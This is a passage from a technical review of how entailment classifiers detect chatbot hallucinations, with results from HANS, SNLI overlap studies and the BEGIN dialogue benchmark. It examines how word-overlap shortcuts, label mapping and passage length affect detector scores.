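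Word overlap predicts the labels of typical pairs much less reliably. Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Learn, Ground*, took 100 SNLI premises with three hypotheses each and ranked the hypotheses by the word sequences they shared with the premise. They labelled the closest hypothesis entailment, the next neutral and the last contradiction. These labels were right 39% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. So overlap is a strong cue mainly when every word in the hypothesis also appears in the premise.

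The preference seems to come from NLI training rather than the underlying language models. In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) tested the language model BERT before any NLI training by rewriting the task as a fill-in-the-blank question. They found no bias towards either label, but a few training examples were enough to bias the model towards entailment. Choosing examples balanced for word overlap reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

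These counts don't prove that a trained classifier uses the cue, because "entailment" is usually the right answer for pairs without new words. A test needs pairs for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, as it does with Responses A and B.

### HANS

McCoy and colleagues built a test set of such pairs, called HANS. It targets three shortcuts, which they call heuristics.

| Heuristic | Rule | Premise | Hypothesis that the rule wrongly accepts |
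|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The premise entails anything made from its words | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | The premise entails any unbroken run of its words | The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | The premise entails any complete phrase or clause inside it | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. |

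Each rule is a special case of the one above it. Response B, which swapped the museum's two dates, is an error of the first kind. A chatbot would make an error of the third kind if it was given the passage "If the grant is approved, the museum will reopen in May" and told the user that the museum will reopen in May.

For each heuristic that HANS tests, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates in which the hypothesis follows from the premise and five in which it doesn't. They generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template, for 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either direction, since a classifier could reject "The book read the student" without looking at the premise. They also used only verbs that appear in the required constructions at least 50 times in MNLI. HANS has only two labels, so neutral and contradiction both count as non-entailment.

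"Right for the Wrong Reasons" examines four models trained on MNLI. DA ignores word order, ESIM reads the words in sequence, and SPINN uses a parse tree of the sentence. The fourth, BERT, was among the best models available at the time.

| Model | MNLI test accuracy | HANS, entailed (range over heuristics) | Not entailed: lexical overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
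| DA | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

All four models labelled nearly every pair "entailment". BERT's balanced accuracy on the lexical-overlap pairs was about 0.56, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, although it labelled 84% of ordinary MNLI pairs correctly. It got 39% right when the premise listed two people, as in "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" followed by "The presidents saw the tourists", but 0% when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object. The swapped pairs are the closest match to Response B.

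McCoy and colleagues tested whether the HANS sentences are simply confusing by giving them to 95 crowdworkers, who averaged 76% accuracy, and three linguists, who averaged 97%. The crowdworkers found HANS difficult, but they were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so difficulty alone wouldn't explain why nearly all of a model's errors go in one direction.

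HANS has one limitation as a test of overlap, which is that the overlap never varies. Every hypothesis takes all its words from the premise. An earlier experiment by Naik and colleagues, which McCoy and colleagues describe, worked the other way round. It appended the words "and true is true" to MNLI hypotheses, which lowers the overlap without changing the right label, and it also found evidence of the heuristic. (An odd phrase might confuse a classifier for other reasons, so the two tests complement each other.)

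### Training on counterexamples

If the training data causes the problem, better data should reduce it. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to MNLI, increasing its size by about 8%, and retrained all four models. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy stayed about the same (84.4% against 84.1%). The model that ignores word order still got only 26% of the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs right, as expected.

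A perfect score on familiar templates could reflect memorisation, so the researchers repeated the training with six of the thirty sentence types left out at a time. BERT still did well on some of the missing types. Its accuracy on subject-object swaps rose from 0% to 100%, although it had trained on no swaps from the templates. But the extra training also created new errors. Beforehand, BERT correctly accepted every pair like "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors." When every passive sentence in the added data had the opposite label, its accuracy on these pairs fell to 0%, apparently because it had replaced a shortcut based on shared words with one based on passives.

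The benefit outside HANS was mixed too. On comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", with the two animals swapped in the hypothesis, the extra training raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. McCoy and colleagues suspect that long sentences improved less because most HANS sentences are short. Knowledge passages usually have longer sentences than HANS, so a good HANS score after such training is weak evidence of how well a detector will perform.

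### Later and larger models

Ordinary test scores don't show how much a classifier depends on the shortcut. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) compared BERT models with similar accuracy on MNLI and found that they got between 5% and 55% of the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs right. On subject-object swaps, the range was 0% to 66%.

Model size and training time explain some of the variation. In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) trained BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, on MNLI for one or six passes through the data. The table gives median accuracies over six runs on the lexical-overlap part of HANS, and the balanced accuracy calculated from them.

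| Model | Passes | Entailed | Not entailed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 97.3% | 3.6% | 50% |
| BERT-base | 6 | 62.0% | 43.5% | 53% |
| BERT-large | 1 | 91.1% | 27.6% | 59% |
| BERT-large | 6 | 82.6% | 68.0% | 75% |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 99.4% | 9.7% | 55% |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 98.0% | 76.8% | 87% |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 99.8% | 81.4% | 91% |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 99.6% | 92.4% | 96% |

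RoBERTa-large nearly solved this part of HANS. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs ranged only from 83.8% to 89.3% across the whole table, so a developer who chose a classifier by its MNLI accuracy would hardly notice the difference on HANS.

Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on the shortcut by the gap between a model's accuracy on entailed pairs and its accuracy on non-entailed pairs. With longer training, BERT-base's gap shrinks from 94 points to 18, but its balanced accuracy barely changes because the model stops answering "entailment" to everything and starts getting the entailed pairs wrong instead. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) also found that, for each heuristic, models that did better on the non-entailed pairs tended to do worse on the entailed ones. A higher score on the non-entailed half of HANS is therefore not enough to show that a model reads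 sentence structure correctly.

Longer training also has limited benefits. Rajaee and colleagues trained the base versions of both models for 20 passes instead of three and tested them on all of HANS. Accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 29% to 33% for BERT and stayed at 48% for RoBERTa. The gains Bandel and colleagues saw may come early in training or be confined to the lexical-overlap pairs, the only ones they tested.

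Results from much larger models favour the second explanation. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) tested general language models on HANS. GPT-4 rejected 92% to 94% of the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs, depending on the test condition, but only 46% to 48% of the subsequence pairs and 35% to 49% of the constituent pairs. It accepted at least 94% of the entailed pairs throughout. These results are not direct evidence about current models, but they show that a model can handle swapped words and still accept a clause that the premise makes conditional.

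More recently, Ignatev and colleagues built 200 pairs in the style of the subsequence heuristic. For example, they paired the premise "The girl who greets the dog laughs" with "The girl laughs", which it entails, and with "The dog laughs", which it doesn't. Both hypotheses share the same number of words with the premise, so counting shared words can't distinguish them. A RoBERTa classifier trained for NLI got 65.5% right, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o got 85% when it judged the hypotheses against images generated from the premises. RoBERTa's score is consistent with still relying on the heuristic, but Ignatev and colleagues don't report accuracy by label, so many of its errors could also be entailments it wrongly rejected.

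### Few shared words

HANS covers only one end of the word-overlap scale. To cover the rest, Rajaee and colleagues grouped SNLI pairs by the share of the hypothesis's words that occur in the premise, the same unigram precision used earlier for responses. They then tested MNLI-trained classifiers on each group.

| Share of hypothesis words found in premise | BERT, entailed | BERT, not entailed | RoBERTa, entailed | RoBERTa, not entailed |
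|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7% | 13.3% | 99.7% | 17.6% |
| 0.8 to under 1 | 92.9% | 83.0% | 95.9% | 92.7% |
| 0.6 to under 0.8 | 85.2% | 86.2% | 91.5% | 84.5% |
| 0.4 to under 0.6 | 74.2% | 91.9% | 85.8% | 90.2% |
| 0.2 to under 0.4 | 64.5% | 95.1% | 78.5% | 93.8% |
| Above 0 to under 0.2 | 55.5% | 96.7% | 68.6% | 96.0% |
| None | 61.6% | 95.2% | 77.2% | 93.6% |

The strong preference for entailment appears only when the hypothesis has no new words. With even slightly less overlap, both classifiers correctly reject most non-entailed pairs. When overlap is low, they instead tend to reject true entailments, and BERT misses more than a third of these when overlap is below 0.4.

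In the museum example, Response B has a word overlap of 1.00, a level at which BERT detected only 13% of the non-entailed pairs. Response A has an overlap of 0.25, where BERT wrongly rejected about 35% of the entailed pairs. These rates are for photo captions and won't carry over exactly to chatbot responses.

Wrongly rejected paraphrases are probably the more common problem in conversation, since few replies use only words from the passage. The good results just below full overlap may also be misleading. In SNLI, a near-copy that doesn't follow often contains a new word that signals the error, as when "Two men in wheelchairs" becomes "Two women in wheelchairs". In a reply such as "Yes, the museum opened in 1998 and closed for repairs in 1932", the only new word is "Yes", and the error is that the dates are swapped. The reply has an overlap of 11/12, or 0.92, but it resembles a HANS swap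 more than it resembles the wheelchair example.

The low-overlap figures are also weaker evidence of a shortcut than HANS is. Recognizing an entailment with hardly any shared words, such as "A couple sits in the grass" and "People are outside", requires knowing how different words relate, so it may be harder. Rajaee and colleagues call the pattern a reverse bias, but their groups differ in difficulty as well as overlap.

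Methods that reduce the high-overlap bias did little to reduce the low-overlap one. The most effective of the three tested, Product of Experts, trains the classifier alongside a weak model that picks up superficial cues, so that the classifier relies on them less. It raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs from 29% to 62%, but lowered its accuracy on entailed pairs from 99% to 72%. On pairs with few shared words, all three methods performed about as badly as ordinary training.

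### Small changes in summaries

HANS and SNLI contain sentences written or generated for research. *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini, 2024) looked for the same behaviour in errors that summarisation models had made. Its detector, InFusE, builds a separate premise for each summary sentence. InFusE ranks the source sentences by entailment score, adds them to the premise one at a time, and stops when the classifier's neutral probability no longer falls.

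Researchers compared the entailment scores of summary sentences from scientific papers and government reports with their ROUGE-2 recall, a measure of the two-word sequences each sentence shares with the premise. Human annotators had marked all of these sentences as unfaithful, so all should have scored near 0, but the scores tended to rise with the overlap. Many sentences with little overlap scored low, and another cluster had both high overlap and high scores.

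When Zhang and colleagues read a sample of the unfaithful sentences with scores near 1, most differed from the source by only a few words or by word order. In one source, memorials with "medium" federal involvement stand either on federal land without federal funding or on nonfederal land with help from a federal agency. The summary swapped the two kinds of land, and InFusE's entailment classifier accepted it. This is a real, model-written example of the error in Response B.

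They also warn that such a classifier will miss small changes that reverse the meaning, such as negation, but they didn't measure how often it misses negations. There is some reason to expect a classifier trained on MNLI to catch more of them than this warning suggests, because in about half of MNLI's counterexamples to the overlap rule, a missing "not" changes the meaning. That reason doesn't extend to a changed date or a swapped name, which no word like "not" signals.

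The sentences in this comparison were also not matched for the kind of error, so some of the trend may reflect how hard the errors are to detect. An unfaithful sentence that shares most of its words with the source usually contains a subtler error than one that shares few, and a careful reader might miss it more often too. The length of the premise may also have an influence, since adding more source sentences to it raised the average score of these unfaithful sentences, even though the added sentences were less relevant.

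### Recent datasets

The cue is hard to keep out of new data. Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-NLI*, built an NLI dataset about Southeast Asian culture and tried to prevent shortcuts from the start. In one example, Dan buys a Golden Pillow from a Thai fruit stall, and the hypothesis that he bought a bedding item is a contradiction because Golden Pillow is a kind of durian. They had GPT-5.2 write the pairs and told it to avoid entailed hypotheses that shared many words with their premises. They then had it rewrite the pairs that a simple word-based model or an existing NLI classifier could solve, and asked native speakers to check the results.

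To see what was left of the cue, they tested a rule that uses nothing but overlap. It labels the hypotheses with the highest overlap entailment, those in the middle contradiction and those with the lowest neutral. Its scores on the English text, as F1 averaged over the labels and weighted by their frequency, were:

| Set | F1 of the overlap rule |
|---|---|
| Before filtering | 56.95% |
| After filtering, normal set | 54.09% |
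| After filtering, hard set of rewritten pairs | 39.66% |

Filtering alone made little difference, and the rule still scored far above the roughly 33% expected from guessing among three equally common labels. Rewriting helped more but had side effects. A rule based on hypothesis length scored 39% on the normal set and 54% on the hard set. Chomphooyod and colleagues attribute the difference to the hard set's larger share of entailed pairs. That uneven mix also makes the two sets' F1 scores difficult to compare.

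The rule uses no trained classifier, so its score describes the dataset and not how any model reaches its answers. Current models do more than count shared words. On the English version of the normal set, GPT-5.4 reached 89% and Gemini 3 Flash 90%. Both scored between 75% and 78% on the hard set, but the hard pairs also require more cultural knowledge, so the drop can't be attributed to the missing overlap cue.

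*MERGE* (Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze, 2025) keeps the word overlap but changes the shared words. The researchers replaced a word that occurs in both the premise and the hypothesis with the same new word in each. In an invented example, "A girl throws a ball in the park" and "A girl is outdoors" would become a pair about a woman. The reasoning, sentence structure and overlap stay the same, so the label should too. Language models proposed the replacements, and the researchers kept only those that fitted the context at least as well as the original word. They rated samples by hand, and between 91% and 100% of the final samples from each dataset met their standard.

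Models classified the individual variants about as well as the originals, but they were much less consistent across variants of the same pair. Zgreabăn and colleagues counted a pair as solved only if a model got at least a given share of its variants right. Most models matched their original accuracy only when that share was about 50% or lower, whereas a fully consistent model would have matched it even at 100%. Replacing verbs generally caused more trouble than replacing adjectives.

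A classifier that relied only on word overlap would have passed this test, because each variant has the same overlap as its original and would get the same label. The inconsistency therefore points to a different weakness, a dependence on the particular words in the pair. A detector with this weakness could accept a sentence about one museum and reject an equally well-supported sentence about another, even if both have the same overlap with their passages.

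## Shared words in dialogue: the BEGIN study

HANS and SNLI contain no dialogue responses, so they cannot be used to measure how much shared words mislead a classifier that checks a chatbot. Dziri and colleagues looked for the same shortcut in dialogue. For the final version of their study, published in 2022, they collected 12,288 chatbot responses, had people label each one, and compared the labels with the output of entailment classifiers and other faithfulness metrics. They called the collection BEGIN (Benchmark for Evaluation of Grounded INteraction).

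### Responses and labels

The responses come from four dialogue models. GPT2 and T5 are general language models, while DoHA and CTRL-DIALOG were built for knowledge-grounded dialogue. DoHA processes the passage and the dialogue history separately, and CTRL-DIALOG is the T5 model that Rashkin and colleagues steered toward faithful responses in *Increasing Faithfulness*. Dziri and colleagues trained each of the four models separately on three collections of human conversations, producing twelve chatbots.

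| Collection | Topics | Knowledge passage | Average passage length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Many | Usually one or two Wikipedia sentences that the wizard selected | 27 words |
| CMU-DoG | Films | A section of a Wikipedia article | 215 words |
| TopicalChat | Many | Facts from Reddit, Wikipedia and news articles | 271 words |

Each chatbot received a knowledge passage and the previous turn from the test portion of its collection, and wrote a reply. Three annotators then read the passage, the previous turn and the reply, and chose one of three labels.

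| Label | Meaning | Share of BEGIN | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully attributable | The passage supports all the information | 23.5% | Given a passage on the rapper Kendrick Lamar, T5 says that he grew up in Compton and started his career as a teenager |
| Not attributable | The passage fails to support at least some of the information | 70.1% | DoHA says that Ringo Starr created Pokémon and George Carlin directed it |
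| Generic | The reply is too bland or vague to convey information | 6.4% | "What else do you know about Zuckerberg?" |

The first two labels correspond to supported and hallucinated responses. "Not attributable" covers contradictions, unsupported additions, off-topic replies, and personal stories and opinions. The Pokémon reply also shows how a chatbot can hallucinate while using words from its source passage. The passage mentions Pokémon, Ringo Starr and George Carlin, but it names the two men as narrators of *Thomas the Tank Engine*.

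Dziri and colleagues gave each response the label that most of its three annotators chose, and dropped responses on which all three disagreed. They trained the annotators on two pilot batches of about 100 examples and checked their work after every 3,000 annotations. Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.7, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Only 30.8% of CTRL-DIALOG's responses were hallucinated, far fewer than for the other three chatbots. Hallucinations come partly from the training data. Dziri and colleagues cite earlier analyses which found that more than 60% of the human replies in these collections are not supported by the passages. A model that learns to imitate such replies also learns to add unsupported information.

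### Training data for the classifiers

Dziri and colleagues trained two language models, T5-base and RoBERTa-large, as classifiers. For training data, they used MNLI, Dialogue NLI and AugWow, an artificial dataset of dialogue responses that a passage supports, refutes or leaves undecided. They also generated their own dataset, BEGIN-Adversarial, with about 8,000 examples and the same three labels as BEGIN.

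| Label | How Dziri and colleagues made the example |
|---|---|
| Supported | They took a human wizard's reply, provided that it had no first-person pronouns and at least 25% of its words occurred in the passage |
| Hallucinated, from an altered passage | They swapped the passage's subject and object, replaced up to two verbs, or replaced up to two names or other entities with others of the same type. GPT2 replied to the altered passage, and they paired its reply with the original passage |
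| Hallucinated, by contradiction | They negated a wizard's reply or replaced its adjectives with antonyms |
| Hallucinated, off topic | They took a wizard's reply to a different passage, from a conversation that began with the same topic |
| Generic | They had GPT2 reply at a low temperature, a setting that favours its most probable wording |

With the museum passage, for example, they might change 1932 to 1951 and give the altered text to GPT2. If GPT2's response gives 1951 as the opening date, it contradicts the original passage. But the response might leave out the date and describe the repairs, in which case the "hallucinated" label would be wrong. Dziri and colleagues inspected examples by hand and found that the method usually produced real hallucinations.

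The altered passages should weaken the shortcut at high overlap, because many of the resulting replies are wrong but share most of their words with the original text. MNLI has very few such examples. But the 25% rule may strengthen the shortcut at low overlap. It removes every supported reply that shares few words with its passage, so a classifier can still learn that low overlap means hallucination. Response A ("It first welcomed visitors in the early thirties"), with an overlap of exactly 0.25, would only just qualify.

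### Scores on three labels

The table gives the results on BEGIN's test set. All figures are percentages, averaged over the three labels with equal weight.

| Training data | T5 precision | T5 recall | T5 F1 | RoBERTa precision | RoBERTa recall | RoBERTa F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 48.6 | 47.9 | 34.6 | 50.5 | 51.1 | 36.4 |
| Dialogue NLI | 40.8 | 56.5 | 25.6 | 40.2 | 46.6 | 27.2 |
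| AugWow | 36.8 | 39.8 | 37.8 | 41.2 | 39.2 | 29.7 |
| BEGIN-Adversarial | 46.7 | 47.4 | 45.9 | 42.6 | 46.1 | 41.1 |
| MNLI, then BEGIN-Adversarial | 46.9 | 49.3 | 45.3 | 44.8 | 45.9 | 45.2 |

These are poor results. A classifier that labeled every response hallucinated would have a macro F1 of about 27.5%, and neither classifier trained on Dialogue NLI beats that. Both models get their best macro F1 when trained on BEGIN-Adversarial, although it is far smaller than the other datasets.

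Dziri and colleagues report a human precision of 96.4%, while no classifier's precision exceeds 50.5%. The human figure is somewhat inflated because it compares each annotator with a majority vote that includes their own vote, but the gap is still very large.

The lead of the classifier trained on BEGIN-Adversarial may be inflated too. Some of its training examples alter passages from the Wizard of Wikipedia test set, which BEGIN also draws on. A GPT2 model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia wrote many of the training examples and is also one of BEGIN's twelve chatbots. The classifier may therefore have trained on the same passages and chatbot style that it was tested on, unlike the classifiers trained on MNLI. Its F1 could be lower than 45.9% on new chatbots and passages.

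### Neutral is not generic

A more serious problem is how Dziri and colleagues translated the classifiers' labels. They treated entailment as supported, contradiction as hallucinated, and neutral as generic. But an unsupported claim, such as the museum's show of Dutch paintings, is normally neutral, so even a correct NLI answer is translated to "generic" and counted as wrong.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a classifier that makes no NLI errors labels 1,000 responses in BEGIN's proportions, and that 20% of the hallucinated responses contradict the passage while 80% add information it doesn't contain.

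| True label | Classifier answers entailment (supported) | Classifier answers contradiction (hallucinated) | Classifier answers neutral (generic) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported (235) | 235 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Hallucinated (701) | 0 | 140 | 561 | 0.33 |
| Generic (64) | 0 | 0 | 64 | 0.19 |

This flawless classifier has a macro F1 of 0.51, only five points above the best result in the study. If half of the hallucinations were contradictions, its score would be 0.64. A detector that merged the neutral and contradiction labels, as Rashkin and colleagues did, would catch all 701 hallucinated responses but also flag the 64 generic ones.

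There is some sign of this in the reported figures. T5 trained on Dialogue NLI has the lowest F1 in the table but the highest recall, 56.5%. A classifier that labels most hallucinated responses "neutral" would produce this combination, because it would also find most of the rare generic responses, which count for a third of the average recall. In the invented example, the average recall is 0.73 despite the F1 of 0.51. AugWow has a similar problem, since Dziri and colleagues mapped its "not enough information" label to generic.

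The BEGIN paper explains the advantage of BEGIN-Adversarial differently. It argues that NLI datasets concentrate on direct contradictions, whereas a hallucination detector also has to recognise information it can't verify. That may be true, but BEGIN-Adversarial is also the only training set whose labels mean the same thing as BEGIN's, so the comparison can't show whether the advantage comes from better training examples or better-matched labels. The mapping doesn't explain why classifiers trained on BEGIN-Adversarial reach only 41% to 46%.

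*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) avoided the problem by dropping the generic responses, which left 11,466 responses, 2,878 of them supported. The table gives the AUROC of three of the paper's detectors. Word overlap is the number of distinct words that the passage and the response share, divided by the number of distinct words in both combined. The entailment classifier is RoBERTa-large trained on MNLI, and MiniCheck is a specialised checker.

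| Detector | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat | All responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.846 | 0.743 | 0.668 | 0.766 |
| Entailment classifier | 0.944 | 0.880 | 0.756 | 0.890 |
| MiniCheck | 0.885 | 0.922 | 0.877 | 0.883 |

In the original study, the same kind of model, trained in the same way, had a macro F1 of 36.4%. F1 and AUROC aren't directly comparable, but a classifier that fails almost completely on dialogue would be unlikely to reach an AUROC of 0.89. Much of the low F1 probably comes from the label mapping and the rare generic class.

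The new figures leave out generic responses such as "I don't know about that", but a detector in use can't drop them in advance. Ding and colleagues' test doesn't show how the classifier would score them. If it gives them a low entailment probability, it will flag them along with the hallucinations.

### Copying and rewording

Dziri and colleagues' main result concerns copying. They measured it with copy density, a formula that *Newsroom* (Grusky, Naaman and Artzi, 2018) introduced for news summaries. Copy density takes into account how long the copied stretches are, whereas simple word overlap only counts words.

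The calculation starts at the first word of the response and finds the longest run of words from there that also occurs in the passage. It marks that run as copied, continues with the next word after it, and skips any word that doesn't occur in the passage. If F is the set of copied runs, |f| the number of words in a run f, and |R| the number of words in the response, then:

copy density = (1/|R|) × Σ |f|², summed over all runs f in F

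Density squares the length of each copied run because each word in the run counts for that length, so a run of four words contributes 4 × 4 = 16. In Grusky and colleagues' example, a ten-word summary with copied runs of three and four words has a density of (9 + 16)/10 = 2.5.

The museum passage was "The museum opened in 1932 and closed for repairs in 1998." The table compares Responses A and B with Response C, which copies the passage correctly.

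| Response | Supported? | Copied runs | Copy density |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "It first welcomed visitors in the early thirties." | Yes | "in"; "the" | (1 + 1)/8 = 0.25 |
| B: "The museum opened in 1998 and closed for repairs in 1932." | No | "The museum opened in"; "1998"; "and closed for repairs in"; "1932" | (16 + 1 + 25 + 1)/11 = 3.91 |
| C: "The museum opened in 1932." | Yes | the whole response | 25/5 = 5.00 |

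Density distinguishes B from C, but word overlap doesn't, because every word of both occurs in the passage. Density also depends on the length of the response, so it doesn't measure copying style alone. A response made up of five consecutive words from the passage has a density of 5, and one that copies all eleven words of the passage has a density of 11, although both are entirely copied.

Dziri and colleagues divided BEGIN's responses into low, medium and high density and compared the scores of seven metrics across these groups. Three of the metrics count shared words, three use language models to compare meaning, and the seventh, Q², generates questions from the response and checks whether the passage gives the same answers. All seven gave high-density hallucinated responses, like B, a higher average score than low-density supported ones, like A.

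This result is almost automatic for the three metrics that count shared words, because the replies were grouped by copying. It is more surprising for the other four, whose models could in principle recognise a paraphrase. On any of these scores, a single threshold low enough to accept accurate rewordings will also pass many copied errors, and raising it enough to stop those errors will flag many accurate rewordings.

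Among low-density responses, which reword the passage, Q² still clearly separated supported responses from hallucinated ones, while the other metrics' scores for the two largely overlapped. But Q² didn't distinguish generic responses from hallucinated ones, and its scores still rose with copying, so on average it too scored copied hallucinations above supported rewordings. Q² would therefore work best on a chatbot that almost always rewords, with a threshold chosen for that chatbot.

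### Did the entailment classifiers make the same mistake?

Dziri and colleagues calculated each RoBERTa entailment classifier's F1 for each label within each density group. For supported responses, F1 was much higher when the response copied the source than when it reworded it. For hallucinated responses, F1 was usually lower when the response copied. They conclude that a hallucinated response with high word overlap is very likely to be classified as supported.

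However, F1 depends on the mix of labels, which almost certainly differs between the groups. In all three collections, supported responses tend to share more words with their passages than hallucinated ones do, according to Ding and colleagues' word-overlap figures. High-density groups should therefore contain a larger share of supported responses.

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 70% of supported responses and 70% of hallucinated ones, regardless of how much they copy. Suppose also that 60% of responses are supported in a high-density group and 10% in a low-density group.

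| Group | F1 on supported responses | F1 on hallucinated responses |
|---|---|---|
| High density | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Low density | 0.32 | 0.81 |

This classifier's predictions don't depend on copying, yet its F1 scores show the pattern that Dziri and colleagues found. That pattern is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Comparing recall on each label across the groups would be a better test, because recall doesn't change with the mix of labels.

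That doesn't rule out a bias toward entailment in the classifiers. Rajaee and colleagues found this bias at full word overlap in photo captions, but it probably occurs in dialogue too.

Ding and colleagues' results put a limit on how far the classifier relies on word overlap. Word overlap has an AUROC of 0.846 on Wizard of Wikipedia, which means it ranks 15.4% of the pairs wrongly. In these pairs, as in the museum example, the hallucinated response shares more words with its passage than the supported one does. The entailment classifier ranks only 5.6% of all pairs wrongly. Even if all its errors fell among the 15.4%, it would still rank the remaining 9.8% correctly, which is 64% of the pairs that word overlap ranks wrongly.

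| Collection | Pairs that word overlap ranks wrongly | Pairs that the classifier ranks wrongly | Minimum share of overlap's errors that the classifier gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 15.4% | 5.6% | 64% |
| CMU-DoG | 25.7% | 12.0% | 53% |
| TopicalChat | 33.2% | 24.4% | 27% |

So the classifier does more than count shared words, at least on the first two collections. The limit is weaker evidence about extreme cases. In many of the pairs that word overlap ranks wrongly, the hallucinated response has only slightly more overlap, and a classifier could rank all of those pairs correctly but still score Response B above Response A. Dziri and colleagues test the extreme cases by comparing high-density with low-density responses, but they report the comparison for the other metrics and not for the classifiers' entailment probabilities.

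Word overlap also works better on some test sets than on others. *TRUE* (2022) compared twelve detectors on eleven datasets. On an earlier version of BEGIN, in which supported sentences copied far more than the others, word overlap had an AUROC of 0.864 and a large entailment classifier had 0.826. On two other dialogue test sets, the classifier did better, with 0.727 and 0.777 against 0.659 and 0.723 for word overlap.

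### Longer passages

Performance in BEGIN also fell as passages got longer. The metrics gave much higher scores to responses from Wizard of Wikipedia, where passages average 27 words, than to those from CMU-DoG (215 words) and TopicalChat (271 words). In the two datasets with longer passages, supported responses scored nearly the same as hallucinated ones, and the classifiers also did worse. For example, RoBERTa trained on MNLI had an F1 on supported responses that was 10 points lower for TopicalChat than for Wizard of Wikipedia. Dziri and colleagues infer that the metrics perform poorly on long passages.

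The difference in passage length is a good reason to expect this. A Wizard of Wikipedia passage is about as long as an MNLI premise, while a TopicalChat passage is roughly twelve times as long. In a long passage, the support for one reply may also be spread over several sentences, with irrelevant sentences around them.

But BEGIN has only three collections, and they differ in much more than length. The Wizard of Wikipedia passage is usually a sentence or two that a person picked for the reply, whereas the other passages cover a whole article section or a set of loosely related facts. The topics and conversational styles also differ. Classifiers trained on BEGIN-Adversarial have an advantage on Wizard of Wikipedia because BEGIN-Adversarial was built from it. TopicalChat has the largest share of hallucinated responses, which by itself lowers the F1 on supported responses.

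AUROC avoids the last of these problems because it doesn't depend on the mix. Ding and colleagues' entailment classifier still declines from 0.944 on Wizard of Wikipedia to 0.880 on CMU-DoG and 0.756 on TopicalChat. The decline is therefore real, but it doesn't closely follow passage length. The average passage grows by 188 words from Wizard of Wikipedia to CMU-DoG, and AUROC falls by 0.064. From CMU-DoG to TopicalChat, it grows by only 56 words, but AUROC falls by 0.124. Something else about TopicalChat must make it difficult for this classifier.

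MiniCheck's results suggest that long passages need not cause a decline. Its AUROC is 0.922 on CMU-DoG and 0.877 on TopicalChat, against 0.885 on the short passages of Wizard of Wikipedia. The entailment classifier's decline may be due to a limit on its input. In their tests on written answers to questions, Ding and colleagues limited that input to 256 tokens, or 512 in a check, while MiniCheck can read 2,048. If the 256-token limit also applied to BEGIN, the classifier never saw the end of an average TopicalChat passage and would have flagged responses whose support lay in the missing part. Those errors would come from the set-up, not from the classifier's ability to read long texts.

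The written answers, which are not dialogue, show the effect of evidence length more directly. The same classifier had an AUROC of 0.904 on a dataset whose evidence averages 103 words and 0.531, close to chance, on one whose evidence averages 321 words. Raising the token limit to 512 didn't help. But when Ding and colleagues compared only answers with evidence of 89 to 180 words, the classifier still scored 0.934 on one dataset and 0.597 on another. Within a single dataset, longer evidence lowered its AUROC by only 0.06 to 0.09. Most of the gap therefore came from other differences between the datasets, and only a little came from length.

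*TRUE* also tests how source length affects detection, using a mixture of summaries, factual claims, paraphrases and dialogue responses. The three best detectors all got worse once the source exceeded 200 tokens, although the large entailment classifier still had an AUROC above 0.825 on sources of more than 500 tokens. Pooling the tasks creates the same difficulty as in BEGIN, because the long sources come mainly from different datasets than the short ones.

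A cleaner experiment would keep the responses fixed and lengthen their passages. For example, adding ten unrelated sentences to the museum passage would not change the support for Response A or the error in Response B, so any change in their scores would come only from the added length and distraction.

### Older chatbots

The models that generated BEGIN's responses date from 2019 to 2021 and made far more errors than a developer would accept in a product. About 75% of the responses are hallucinated, excluding generic replies. If a detector caught 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flagged 20% of supported responses, 92% of its flags would be correct on these responses, compared with 31% for a chatbot that hallucinates in 10% of its responses.

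The error rates would probably change as well. Many hallucinations in BEGIN are as blatant as the claim that Ringo Starr created Pokémon, while a newer chatbot is more likely to get a single date or name wrong in an otherwise accurate reply. Newer chatbots may also produce more responses like A, because they may reword their passages more freely. Ding and colleagues' 2026 test doesn't settle either point, because it uses the same old responses. Its AUROC of 0.89 measures how well an entailment classifier separates good replies from bad ones by GPT2, T5, DoHA and CTRL-DIALOG. A developer who wants to check a current chatbot would need labelled responses from that chatbot.

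## Opinions, small talk and unstated context

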